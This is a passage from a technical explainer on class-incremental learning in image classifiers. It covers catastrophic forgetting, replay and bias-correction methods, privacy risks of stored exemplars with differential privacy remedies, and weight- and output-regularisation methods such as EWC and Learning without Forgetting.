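The left factor is within-task prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning requires, and the right factor is task identification. The equation is the usual rule for conditional probabilities and holds for any classifier as long as no input belongs to two tasks. If the camera assigns battery a probability of 0.95 within the first task but assigns the first task only 0.70, the overall probability of battery is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. For the photograph with logits of 3 and 3.5, the factors were 0.88 and 0.40. Their product is the 35% probability that put the battery in the metal bin.

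Cross-entropy turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum of two losses. The loss for a probability of 0.665 is 0.41, of which 0.05 comes from within-task prediction and 0.36 from task identification. Kim and colleagues prove that if the two losses are at most ε and δ, the total is at most ε + δ, and conversely that if the total is at most η, so is each loss. A good class-incremental model therefore has to be good at both within-task prediction and task identification, whether or not its designers treated them separately.

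Their next theorem connects task identification with out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of inputs that belong to none of the classes a model has learned. It uses one detector per task, which estimates whether an image belongs to that task. Good task identification gives good detectors and vice versa, but the guarantee on task identification weakens as tasks accumulate. If each detector's loss is at most 0.1, the bound on the task-identification loss is 0.32 with three tasks and 1.05 with ten. In the worst case with ten tasks, the correct task would get a probability of 35%.

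These results are about probabilities, and accuracies can't always be multiplied in the same way. If a camera picks the right task for 70% of images, and would pick the right class for 95% of them given the task, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 70%, depending on how often both errors fall on the same images. The theorems also describe a finished model and don't explain how to train one. Kim and colleagues used them to build methods that combine strong detectors with task-incremental techniques that hardly forget, and report large gains over their baselines. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same decomposition without storing old images. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023), Lin, Shao and colleagues object that a standard detector wastes information, because a developer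 often has replay data from the other tasks and can compare each task with them.

To find out why the model forgot, the plant only has to rerun the test and ignore the logits of the other four materials. If the camera then separates glass from batteries as well as it ever did, the model has kept the old distinction but failed at task identification.

### What a training step does to the old loss

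The tests so far locate the damage after an update. The gradients show how it builds up during one. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on old data and g_new the gradient on new data. A step of gradient descent on the new data moves the weights by −η · g_new. For a small step, the old loss changes by its slope times this movement:

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

For a network with two weights, g_old = (1, 0), g_new = (−0.5, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the inner product is −0.5, so the old loss rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The step changes the weights by (0.05, −0.1), and the old loss rises because the first weight increases. If g_new were (0.5, 1), the old loss would fall by 0.05, and training on the new classes would help the old ones.

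This approximation fails just when it matters most. Since g_old is almost zero when an update begins (the condition behind the stability gap), the formula predicts no forgetting at first. The missing part is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes as the weights move:

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. If the old loss in the example has a curvature of 10 along the second weight and none along the first, the step of −0.1 in that second weight adds ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, and the total rise doubles to 0.10. If the curvature were along the first weight instead, the same step would add only 0.0125. The harm from a step therefore depends heavily on whether it points along a sharp direction, where the old loss curves steeply.

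#### New training finds the sharp directions

In a trained deep network, very few directions are sharp, so a random step would lie almost entirely outside them. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the first new-task step, measured by squared length, lay within the sharpest 0.06% of directions. This happened with three network designs on split CIFAR-100, with rotated digits, and even when the old task was to classify photographs and the new one was to judge the sentiment of sentences.

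They express the effect in a formula that applies when the old task has been learned well enough for g_old to vanish:

forgetting ≈ ½ × α × (squared length of the update) × (average curvature over all directions)

The factor α averages 1 over random directions. In the two-weight example, the average curvature is 5 and the squared length is 0.0125, so a curvature term of 0.05 means α = 1.6. In the deep networks, α was around a thousand, and random changes of the same size caused negligible forgetting. The first-order term accounted for little of the rise in old loss and sometimes predicted a fall, while the curvature term matched the rise well in the first steps.

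Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weights learned on the old task. Training with the usual penalty on large weights leaves each layer transmitting signals strongly in only a few directions. A new-task gradient for one layer passes through all the other layers, and the curvature of the old loss depends on those same layers, so both are concentrated in the same few directions. This would explain why the alignment appears with unrelated data and why it is much stronger in networks with two layers than in networks with one.

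The best evidence that the alignment matters is that forgetting fell as the alignment was reduced, even though the updates didn't get smaller and the old loss didn't get flatter. Gradient projection, which restricts the directions an update may take, reduced α to around a hundred, and an added restriction reduced it further. The theory is less complete than the measurements, because the proof covers only the first step of training in networks without nonlinear units, with new data that are random rotations of the old. "Adversarial" is an analogy, since ordinary training doesn't search for the changes that would do most harm.

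### Some classes lose far more than others

If the camera started at 0.95 accuracy on both batteries and glass, it lost 75 points on batteries and 5 on glass. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) found that such gaps also arise outside this example, even when the same number of images is stored for each class. They examined 1,200 updates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with many class orders and with 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class in storage. Every old class had the same share of replay. They measured the forgetting of a class as the fraction of its original accuracy that it had lost, which for the camera would be 0.79 for batteries and 0.05 for glass.

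| Updates | Most minus least forgotten class | Worse half minus better half |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, second | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, third | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, second | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, third | 0.71 | 0.27 |

So the camera's gap of 0.74 would be fairly ordinary. Tamajo and colleagues conclude from the middle column that imbalance grows with each update, but this is less certain. The third update has more old classes to compare than a second update of the same size, and the distance between the extremes tends to widen with the number of classes. The difference between the halves, which is less sensitive to the number of classes, hardly changed.

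To find out why some classes suffer more, the researchers computed three quantities for each old class from the gradients of the last layer. The first is how much the class's stored images pull the weights against the direction in which its full training set would have moved them. The second is the same mismatch for the stored images of the other old classes, and the third is how much the new classes pull on the old class's own weight vector. The first quantity was the best single predictor of how the classes ranked by forgetting, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny ImageNet, where 1 would be a perfect match. All three together reached 0.88 to 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 to 0.77 on Tiny ImageNet. An earlier explanation, that old classes suffer when they resemble the new ones before the update starts, had a correlation of only 0.25 for third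 updates on Tiny ImageNet.

New classes still seem to play a part. When Tamajo and colleagues repeated an update, changing only the new classes, an old class's stored images tended to become more misleading in the runs where the new classes pulled harder on it. Adding metal may therefore make twenty stored battery photographs a worse substitute for the full set. The paper acknowledges that these are correlations. They would also be hard to use as a warning system, because computing the mismatch requires the full old training data, which a plant relying on replay doesn't have, and the plant must choose what to store before it knows which classes come next.

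#### Weighting the new examples

Park, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, try to prevent unequal forgetting by changing how much each new image counts in training. They start from the first-order formula, which implies that a training step widens the gap between two groups' losses if the new gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient of the group that is doing well and a negative one with that of the group that is doing badly. In a small artificial example, the gradient of a new class was at 127 degrees to that of one old class, which lost accuracy, and at 88 degrees to that of another, which was stable.

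Their method, Fairness-aware Sample Weighting (FSW), gives every new example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. At the start of each pass through the data, it predicts the loss of each group G after a weighted step:

L̃(G) = L(G) − η g_G · (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ

It then chooses the weights that minimise unfairness plus λ times the average predicted loss on the new classes. When the groups are the classes themselves, unfairness is the average distance between a class's predicted loss and the overall mean. The predicted losses are linear in the weights, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Groups can also be subdivisions of a class, such as clean and dirty batteries.

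Park and colleagues tested FSW on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing, digits on coloured backgrounds (Biased MNIST), survey data on drug use, and short biographies labelled by occupation. Gender defined the groups in the last two. All the replay methods stored 32 examples per group. In the table, accuracy is averaged over all updates. For MNIST, disparity is the average gap between a class's error rate and the overall error rate. For Biased MNIST, it is the average gap between the accuracy for one background colour within a class and the accuracy for the whole class.

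| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST disparity | Biased MNIST accuracy | Biased MNIST disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 98.9% | 0.003 | 94.4% | 0.108 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 45.5% | 0.326 | 44.9% | 0.016 |
| iCaRL | 91.8% | 0.048 | 80.2% | 0.365 |
| WA, a head-correction method | 91.1% | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.140 |
| FSW | 92.5% | 0.032 | 90.9% | 0.119 |

FSW had the lowest disparity of the three replay methods on both MNIST and Biased MNIST, with competitive accuracy. It also had the lowest disparity on the clothing pictures, at 0.039 against 0.047 for iCaRL, but iCaRL was more accurate (85.2% against 82.4%). The weighting clearly helped on MNIST, where the same training without it gave a disparity of 0.051. On Biased MNIST, removing the weighting raised disparity only from 0.119 to 0.126, a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

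Disparity scores are as easy to misread as forgetting scores. Naive fine-tuning has by far the best disparity score on Biased MNIST because it completely forgets old digits on every background. iCaRL performs fairly evenly across the plain digits, but it is the least even method in the table when background colour defines the groups. A plant that checks only for differences between its six materials could fail to notice that its camera recognises clean batteries but misses dirty ones.

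FSW also depends on the first-order approximation, which Peng and colleagues found to capture little of the forgetting in their unprotected networks. Park and colleagues' setting is more favourable, since they use replay and FSW recomputes the weights before every pass. Even so, they report that the approximation's error is large at the start of each new task, when unfamiliar classes arrive, and small after further passes. The weights are therefore least reliable when old accuracy is most likely to collapse. Most of the tests used networks with two small hidden layers. The time needed to solve the linear program grows with the square of the number of new examples, and was a few seconds for about 12,000.

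The sorting plant needs a minimum accuracy on batteries, measured separately for clean and dirty ones, regardless of the average accuracy across classes. Equal error rates would be the wrong target because an optimiser can make the classes more equal by recognising fewer shirts, which does nothing to prevent battery fires.

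## Storing old examples and training on them again

The most direct way to protect the camera's accuracy on batteries is to keep some battery photographs and train on them again. This is called replay, and an update with replay has four steps:

1. The developer combines the new task's images with the exemplars of all old classes.
2. The network trains on the combined set, starting from its current weights. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over new images and exemplars alike.
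3. If the store has a fixed size, the developer discards some exemplars of each old class to make room.
4. While all images of the new classes are still at hand, the developer picks exemplars from them.

If the plant keeps a fixed total of 600 photographs, it has 300 each of glass and batteries after update 1, 150 of each material after update 2, and 100 of each after update 3. Batteries and tin cans now appear in the same training set, so telling them apart lowers the model's loss.

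### Which images to keep

Random choice is the simplest method. Zhou and colleagues also describe methods that prefer difficult images, such as those near the boundary between two classes. The most common alternative is herding, which Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, used to pick images whose average features stay close to the average of the whole class. If μ is the class average, the k-th exemplar pₖ is the image x that minimises

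‖ μ − (1/k) [φ(x) + φ(p₁) + … + φ(pₖ₋₁)] ‖

Suppose five battery photographs had only one feature each, with values 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 and a mean of 5. Herding takes 4 first because it is nearest the mean. It then takes 7, since 4 and 7 average 5.5, and then 3, which brings the average to 4.67. To shrink the store later, the developer drops exemplars from the end of the list, and the rest still average close to the class mean. This works even if the plant has deleted all its other battery photographs.

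However, herding chooses examples by their features, which the next update will change. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) compared iCaRL with and without herding, found no significant difference, and attributed this to the changing features. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported a final accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 56.7% with herding and 55.6% with random selection. The plant could therefore choose at random and lose little accuracy. It would probably gain more by making sure that some of the stored batteries are dirty.

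### Classifying by the nearest mean

iCaRL uses its classifier head only for training. To classify an image, it averages the features of each class's exemplars and picks the class with the nearest average:

μₖ = average of φ(p) over the exemplars p of class k

prediction = the class k that minimises ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖

When the feature extractor drifts, a weight vector in the head doesn't adjust with it, but the averages do because iCaRL recomputes them with the current extractor. iCaRL also scales all feature vectors and averages to length one, so a new class can't be favored for having a longer vector.

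Besides storing exemplars, iCaRL uses distillation, which trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs for old classes. Rebuffi and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 exemplars. The figures are average incremental accuracies.

| Version | 2 classes per update | 10 classes per update | 50 classes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iCaRL | 57.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
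| Head instead of nearest mean | 36.6% | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| No distillation | 57.6% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
| Head, no distillation | 57.0% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Head and distillation, no exemplars | 11.7% | 44.4% | 64.5% |

The exemplars matter most when there are many small updates. The evidence for the nearest-mean rule is weaker than it looks from the first two rows. With two classes per update, the rule adds 20 points with distillation but only 0.6 without it, so in long sequences it may mostly have made up for damage that distillation did to the head. With larger updates, the rule helps with or without distillation, though sometimes only slightly.

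A few exemplars seem to be enough to estimate the class averages. When Rebuffi and colleagues computed the averages from all the training images instead, accuracy with ten classes per update rose only from 64.1% to 64.5%.

### Twenty-two images against five hundred

In the last of ten updates on CIFAR-100, the 2,000 exemplars are split among 90 old classes, or about 22 each, while each of the ten new classes has 500 images. A random batch of 128 from the combined set contains about nine images of each new class, but about two-thirds of batches contain no images of any given old class. In those batches the old class is always a wrong answer, so the head comes to favour new classes.

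The developer could balance the sampling by drawing the same number of images from every class. Each old image would then come up about 22 times as often as each new one. Because this repetition adds no variety, the network might learn those particular photographs without learning much about their classes.

For ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the usual store holds 20,000 images. Just before the last of ten updates, that is 22 images per old class, while each new class has nearly 1,300.

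#### Correcting the new logits

Wu and colleagues accept the imbalance during training and correct the logits afterwards. Their method, BiC (short for bias correction), leaves the old logits alone and adjusts all the new ones with the same two numbers:

qₖ = zₖ for old classes

qₖ = αzₖ + β for new classes

Before training, the developer sets aside a tenth of the exemplars, and as many images of each new class as of each old one. After training the network on the rest, the developer freezes it and chooses the α and β that minimize cross-entropy on the held-out images. Exemplars from the training set would estimate the bias poorly, because the network has fitted them closely and their features occupy a narrower region than those of unseen images.

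For the battery photograph that scored 3 for battery and 3.5 for metal, α = 0.9 and β = −0.4 would lower the metal logit to 2.75. The probability of battery would rise from 35% to 51%, so the battery would go into the right bin. A tin can that scored 5 for metal and 2 for battery would still be classified as metal, because its metal logit would fall only to 4.1.

On CIFAR-100, with 20 classes added at a time, BiC raised final accuracy from 40.3% to 56.7%. Retraining the head on all the original data gave 60.9%, so BiC's two correction parameters closed about four-fifths of the gap. Holding out more of the exemplars, four in ten, lowered final accuracy to 51.2% because it left too few old images for training.

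BiC's gain over other methods depended on the scale. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, BiC ended 16 points below joint training and iCaRL ended 45 points below. Wu and colleagues read iCaRL's score off a graph in its original paper. On CIFAR-100, the two methods did about equally well. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of imbalance and more classes that look alike.

#### Rescaling the new weights

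Weight Aligning needs no held-out images. It compares the average length of the old and new weight vectors in the head and shortens the new ones to match:

γ = (average length of old vectors) / (average length of new vectors)

wₖ ← γwₖ for new classes

If the old vectors had an average length of 2 and the new ones 2.5, γ would be 0.8. The metal logit would fall from 3.5 to 2.8, and the model would again classify the battery photograph correctly.

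*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) introduced the method and tested it on CIFAR-100, with the classes arriving in five groups of 20. It raised final accuracy by 7.5 points in a network trained without distillation and by more than 16 points in one trained with it. Distillation alone helped very little, and Wu and colleagues likewise found that it added only half a point before the bias correction. The 2019 paper explains that distillation keeps the old classes in the right order among themselves. For a picture of a cat, it puts "cat" back above "fish", but the new class "lion" still outscores both until the correction lowers its score.

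This correction is riskier for a plant that adds only two materials at a time, because the average length of two vectors depends heavily on each of them. Its variance is ten times that of an average over twenty. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) warns that full alignment can therefore rescale too much when few classes arrive, and proposes applying only part of it. With too much rescaling, the camera would send tin cans to the battery bin.

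#### Getting more from each exemplar

Recent work also tries to make the stored images more varied. A technique called mixup blends two training images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends images of a battery and a bottle into one image labelled 70% battery and 30% plastic. In *GradMix*, Kim, Hwang and Whang (2025) found that random blending can increase forgetting because the gradients of some blends conflict with those of the old classes. By their criterion, about half of random blends harmed old classes more than the unblended image would have. Mixup still raised overall accuracy slightly on CIFAR-100, but lowered it on Tiny ImageNet.

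Once per pass through the data, GradMix identifies the pairs of classes that give harmful blends and replaces them with helpful pairs. With 32 exemplars per class and ten updates on CIFAR-100, it reached an average incremental accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 49.1% for plain replay. Plain replay with 64 exemplars per class reached 55.5%, so a plant with enough disk space could get the same benefit by keeping twice as many photographs.

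All these figures are below the 64.1% that Rebuffi and colleagues reported for iCaRL in 2016, also with ten classes per update. The networks and training schedules differ, so this doesn't prove that iCaRL is better. But GradMix's five-point gain is over plain replay, so it is weak evidence of how much the field has improved since 2016.

### Generated images and stored features

If the plant can't keep photographs, it can train a generative model on the old images and use it to generate substitutes. The generator stays the same size however many tasks arrive. Khademi Nori, Kim and Wang (2025) point out two drawbacks in *Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*. Unless the generator is very large, its images are poor enough to cause significant forgetting. The generator also has to learn new classes without forgetting the old ones, which may be at least as hard as the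 original problem.

One compromise is to use an encoder to compress each exemplar into a short code, and a decoder to turn the codes back into images for replay. The decoder learns to memorise the stored images, whereas most generative models are meant to produce new ones. The codes need about a tenth of the memory of raw images, though the total still grows with the number of tasks.

A model can also replay features without recreating the images. Rebuffi and colleagues had rejected stored features because they go out of date when the extractor changes, but this doesn't happen if the extractor is frozen. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen extractor pretrained on ImageNet. The method groups each class's features into several clusters and stores only each cluster's mean and the variance of each feature. During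 later updates, it draws random feature vectors from these distributions and trains a small adapter and the classifier on them, together with the real features of new images.

With ten classes per update on CIFAR-100, the method raised final accuracy to 37.1%, from 9.1% for naive fine-tuning, which is a very weak baseline. Most of the gain came from the replayed features, and a smaller part from an extra loss that keeps classes apart. The method needs little storage. For an extractor with 512 features, one cluster would take four kilobytes, slightly more than one uncompressed CIFAR-100 image. The method can't adapt the extractor, so it depends on whether the pretrained features already separate the classes, such as batteries and cans.

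### When to retrain from scratch

Replay carries both the stored images and the trained weights into the next update. GDumb, a deliberately simple method, tests whether the weights are worth keeping. *FETCH* (2024) describes GDumb as storing up to a fixed number of images, shared equally among the classes, and removing images from the largest class when the store is full. After each task, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored images alone. This training set is balanced, so it doesn't bias the head toward new classes, but GDumb makes no use of images outside the store.

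It nevertheless outperformed many earlier methods. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) summarises its central claim, that a baseline using only the latest store can recover the performance of methods designed to reduce forgetting. If that were generally true, protecting old weights would not improve performance over that baseline.

*Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) compared the final accuracies of GDumb and replay plus BiC on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

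| Stored images | GDumb | Replay with BiC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.8% | 42.5% |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 49.0% |
| 2,000 | 48.7% | 54.7% |

Incremental training added about 19 points with five images per class but only six with twenty. Part of that advantage comes from the newest classes, since replay trains on all their images and GDumb doesn't. The comparison used only about 118,000 trainable weights, so the gap may differ in larger networks. A developer can easily run GDumb on the same stored examples, and a replay method that doesn't beat it gains nothing from its earlier training.

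GDumb trains only on the stored examples. An operator who still has all the old data can do joint training, and the main argument against that is the amount of computation it requires. In the last of ten updates on CIFAR-100, one pass over the training data covers 50,000 images with joint training and 7,000 with replay from a store of 2,000.

But comparisons that count only stored images leave out how much computing the incremental methods use. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) objected that most research limits access to old data but not computation, while real systems are mainly short of computing power and time. They fixed the computing budget and compared ways of sampling data, several forms of distillation, and training only part of the network. They used two large image collections, ImageNet2K and Continual Google Landmarks V2, and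 between 20 and 200 steps. They concluded that most existing methods need too much computation for realistic budgets. Distillation, for example, normally has to run every image through the old network as well as the new one, so the same budget allows fewer training steps.

Full retraining is therefore the better choice when the operator is still allowed to use the old data and can process it before the update is due. Suppose the plant has 2,000 photographs of each of its six materials. For update 3, full retraining would process 12,000 images per pass, and replay with 600 exemplars would process 4,600. Processing 7,400 fewer images per pass a few times a year isn't worth even a small increase in missed batteries.

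Incremental updates become a stronger option compared with full retraining when a system has thousands of classes and changes every day, or when it has to train on a small device. An operator can also combine the two, making quick incremental updates between occasional full retraining runs.

### What stored examples expose

Storing old examples creates a privacy risk that a bigger disk doesn't remove, because anyone who gets into the store can see them. Even photographs of rubbish can show the address on a parcel or the name on a medicine packet, and a hospital's exemplars are its patients' scans. Compression offers little protection if the decoder is stored with the codes, since the decoder is designed to restore the images almost exactly.

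*Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues, 2024) adds that keeping such data for a long time can break rules on data minimisation and storage limits, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Deleting the stored data removes this risk, but a trained model can also leak information about its training data. For instance, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set.

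Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the released model. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ by one person's example. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The inequality must hold in both directions, so it limits how much adding or removing the example can change the probability of any result. If a result has a 1% probability without a patient's scan, ε = 1 limits its probability with the scan to about 2.7%, plus the tiny δ. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the formula gives no useful limit for such a result. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping each example's influence on a training step and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. The guarantee applies only to what the hospital releases, so it doesn't protect raw scans on the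 hospital's own disk.

#### A new class can give a patient away

Tobaben and colleagues found a privacy leak that training the weights privately doesn't prevent. A classifier has to come with a list of its possible answers, and in class-incremental learning, new data can add to this list. Suppose a hospital's model can answer "healthy" or "type 1 diabetes", and a scan from a single patient with a rarer form is added to the training data. After the update, the list has a third answer, so an attacker who knows about this patient can be certain that the scan was in the data.

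In the proof, only D′ contains the rare label, so the models trained on D and D′ have different lists of answers, and no result is possible under both. The set of all results with the longer list then has probability 1 under D′ and 0 under D, which violates the definition for every ε and every δ below 1. The example is a worst case, and the paper doesn't report an attack on a real hospital. Earlier work on private continual learning overlooked the problem, perhaps because the standard benchmarks have a fixed, publicly known list of classes.

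One remedy is to decide with some randomness which labels to publish. The hospital counts the examples of each class, adds random noise, and publishes the label only if the result exceeds a threshold k:

k = ⌈ (1/ε) · ln( (exp(ε) + 2δ − 1) / ((exp(ε) + 1)δ) ) ⌉

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, k is 16. The noise is always between −k and k, so a class with at least 33 examples always appears on the list. A class with fewer than 13 has at least a 99% chance of being left out. Leaving out the rare disease protects the patient who has it, but the model then can't learn to diagnose it.

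The other remedy is to choose the list without looking at the patients' data, for instance from a public medical classification. The hospital can then move labels that aren't on the list into a broader category or discard their examples. A rare disease remains a possible answer if the list includes it, although the model may still have too few examples to recognise it. Merging diagnoses into broader categories makes the model's answers less specific but can make each category easier to learn.

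Tobaben and colleagues tested both remedies with a pretrained network on split CIFAR-100 and Split-ImageNet-R, another image benchmark. Publishing the labels left less of the privacy budget ε for training. When each class appeared in only one task, publishing them took less than a tenth of the budget and lowered accuracy only a little. When many classes were spread over several tasks, each task had fewer examples per class, and accuracy fell noticeably at ε = 1 but much less at ε = 8. Using a public list up to 1,000 times longer than necessary hardly reduced accuracy further. The loss came from updating existing classes in every task, which added noise each time.

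One of their private classifiers resembles iCaRL's nearest-mean rule. It uses a frozen pretrained feature extractor, scales each feature vector to length one, sums the vectors in each class, and adds noise to each sum. It assigns a new image to the class whose sum is closest in direction to the image's feature vector. It stores sums rather than averages because an average requires the number of examples in the class, which is also private. The method stores no exemplars, but it was more accurate at both ε = 1 and ε = 8 than an earlier private method that stores them.

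These guarantees assume that the pretraining images are public and that each patient's data appear in only one task. If a patient returns and the hospital uses the new scans in a later update, the hospital has to account for the combined privacy loss.

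## Limiting what the update may change

A hospital that has to delete its old scans can usually keep the model it trained on them. It can then limit how much an update changes the model by protecting the weights, the outputs, or each layer's responses to old inputs. The best-known methods are elastic weight consolidation for weights, Learning without Forgetting for outputs, and Gradient Projection Memory for layer responses, none of which stores images.

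### Penalising changes to important weights

A large network usually has many settings of its weights that perform equally well, so there is probably a good solution for the new task close to the old one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to find it. EWC in effect attaches a spring to every weight, and the spring is stiffer if the weight mattered more for the old task:

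L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of all the springs together. The importance is the weight's Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average over old images x of Σ_y p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

For every old image and every possible answer y, the developer computes how fast the log-probability of that answer changes with weight i. F is the average of the squares of these rates, with each answer weighted by the probability the model gives it. A weight with F = 0 can move slightly without affecting any output. Near a minimum of the old loss, F also approximates that loss's curvature, so the penalty estimates how much the old loss will rise.

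Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. The old data define a probability distribution over the weights, which serves as the prior for the new task. They approximate this distribution with a bell curve centred on the old weights. They also treat the weights as independent, so EWC can fail to prevent two weight changes that are harmful only in combination.

Suppose a network has two weights, with F₁ = 0.1 and F₂ = 9, and the new task would like to raise both by 1. Write d₁ and d₂ for the actual changes. With λ = 1, EWC minimises

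½(d₁ − 1)² + ½(d₂ − 1)² + ½(0.1d₁² + 9d₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives dᵢ = 1/(1 + Fᵢ). The table compares this solution with naive fine-tuning and with a uniform penalty of 4.55 on each weight, which has the same total stiffness. The comparison assumes F equals the true curvature.

| | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.55 | 0 |
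| Uniform penalty | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| EWC | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

EWC does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks because it lets the unimportant weight move almost freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way. The uniform penalty restricted the network too much for it to learn the second task properly, while EWC let it learn the second task and retain the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. But permuted MNIST keeps the same ten answers throughout, so these experiments provide little evidence about adding classes.

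#### Where the importance scores go wrong

Confident predictions give low scores. If the camera assigns a photograph probabilities of 88% battery and 12% glass, the Fisher information of the battery logit is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11. At 99.9% battery, it is 0.001. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness because the weights behind the best-learned predictions get almost no protection. The low score is correct for tiny weight changes, which barely affect a confident prediction, but an update can move the weights much further.

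Developers also compute F in different ways, often without saying which. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, points out that popular software libraries sum the gradients over a batch before squaring them, which lets gradients of opposite sign cancel. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with task labels, this shortcut reached 83.4% accuracy, exact computation 84.9%, and training without a penalty 69.5%. Exact computation on only 500 images reached 84.6% and was much faster than using them all. He considers the differences between the variants significant, though the 1.5-point gap between the shortcut and full exact computation is less than twice the standard error if the runs were independent. The shortcut clearly changes which λ works. On split MNIST, it needed a value orders of magnitude larger than exact computation did, so a developer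 who copies λ from another paper may leave the old task almost unprotected.

EWC also makes the network less able to learn with every update. *NORACL* (2026) derives that the share of new information a network of fixed size can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. In the example above, if every task gave a weight an importance of 1, the second task could move the weight only half as far as it would without the penalty, and the tenth task only a tenth as far.

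### Holding the outputs near the old model's

A network can change its weights a great deal and still give the same answers. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, therefore constrain the outputs, using only the new task's images:

1. The developer runs each new image through the old network and records its probabilities for the old classes.
2. The developer adds outputs for the new classes and trains only these at first, with everything else frozen.
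3. The whole network then trains on the new labels and the recorded probabilities together.

The loss for an image x with label y is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ Σₖ q′ₖ log p′ₖ

where the sum runs over the old classes, q′ₖ is the recorded probability and p′ₖ the current one, both at a temperature of 2. The second term is the distillation loss.

Suppose the old camera gives a tin can a logit of 2 for battery and 0 for glass. These logits correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%, or 73% and 27% at temperature 2. The updated camera has to learn both that the picture shows metal and that it looks more like a battery than like glass. A picture with no battery in it therefore still provides some training information about batteries. The exact form of the distillation loss matters little, since Li and Hoiem got similar results with other reasonable choices.

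The choice of images matters more. *Learning without Forgetting* acknowledges that new images may represent the old ones poorly, and *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) says the method should help when the new images resemble the old ones. Pictures of shirts, for example, probably reveal little about how the old camera recognises glass.

Li and Hoiem report results close to joint training, using separate outputs for each task. Experiments with A-LTM, a nearly identical method developed independently, led to the opposite conclusion, that keeping the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of data. They started from a network trained on a large dataset and added smaller tasks, while the A-LTM experiments started with a small dataset and added larger ones. A plant whose first model learned from a few hundred photographs is likely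 to get results closer to those of A-LTM.

### Restricting the direction of each step

Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. If an update changes W by ΔW, the layer's output for an old input x changes by ΔW · x, so the output stays the same if this product is zero. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) use this condition in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* to decide which updates to allow.

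The gradient of a layer for one image is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal coming back from the next layer. It therefore always lies along the layer's input. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) removes the part of each new gradient that lies along old inputs:

1. After a task, the developer runs a sample of its images through the network and collects the inputs to each layer in a matrix.
2. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the inputs' squared length each accounts for. The developer keeps the fewest directions that reach a threshold, such as 95%, and stores them as the columns of a matrix M.
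3. During the next update, every gradient G becomes G − GMMᵀ.
4. After that update, the developer adds the important directions of the new task that M doesn't yet contain.

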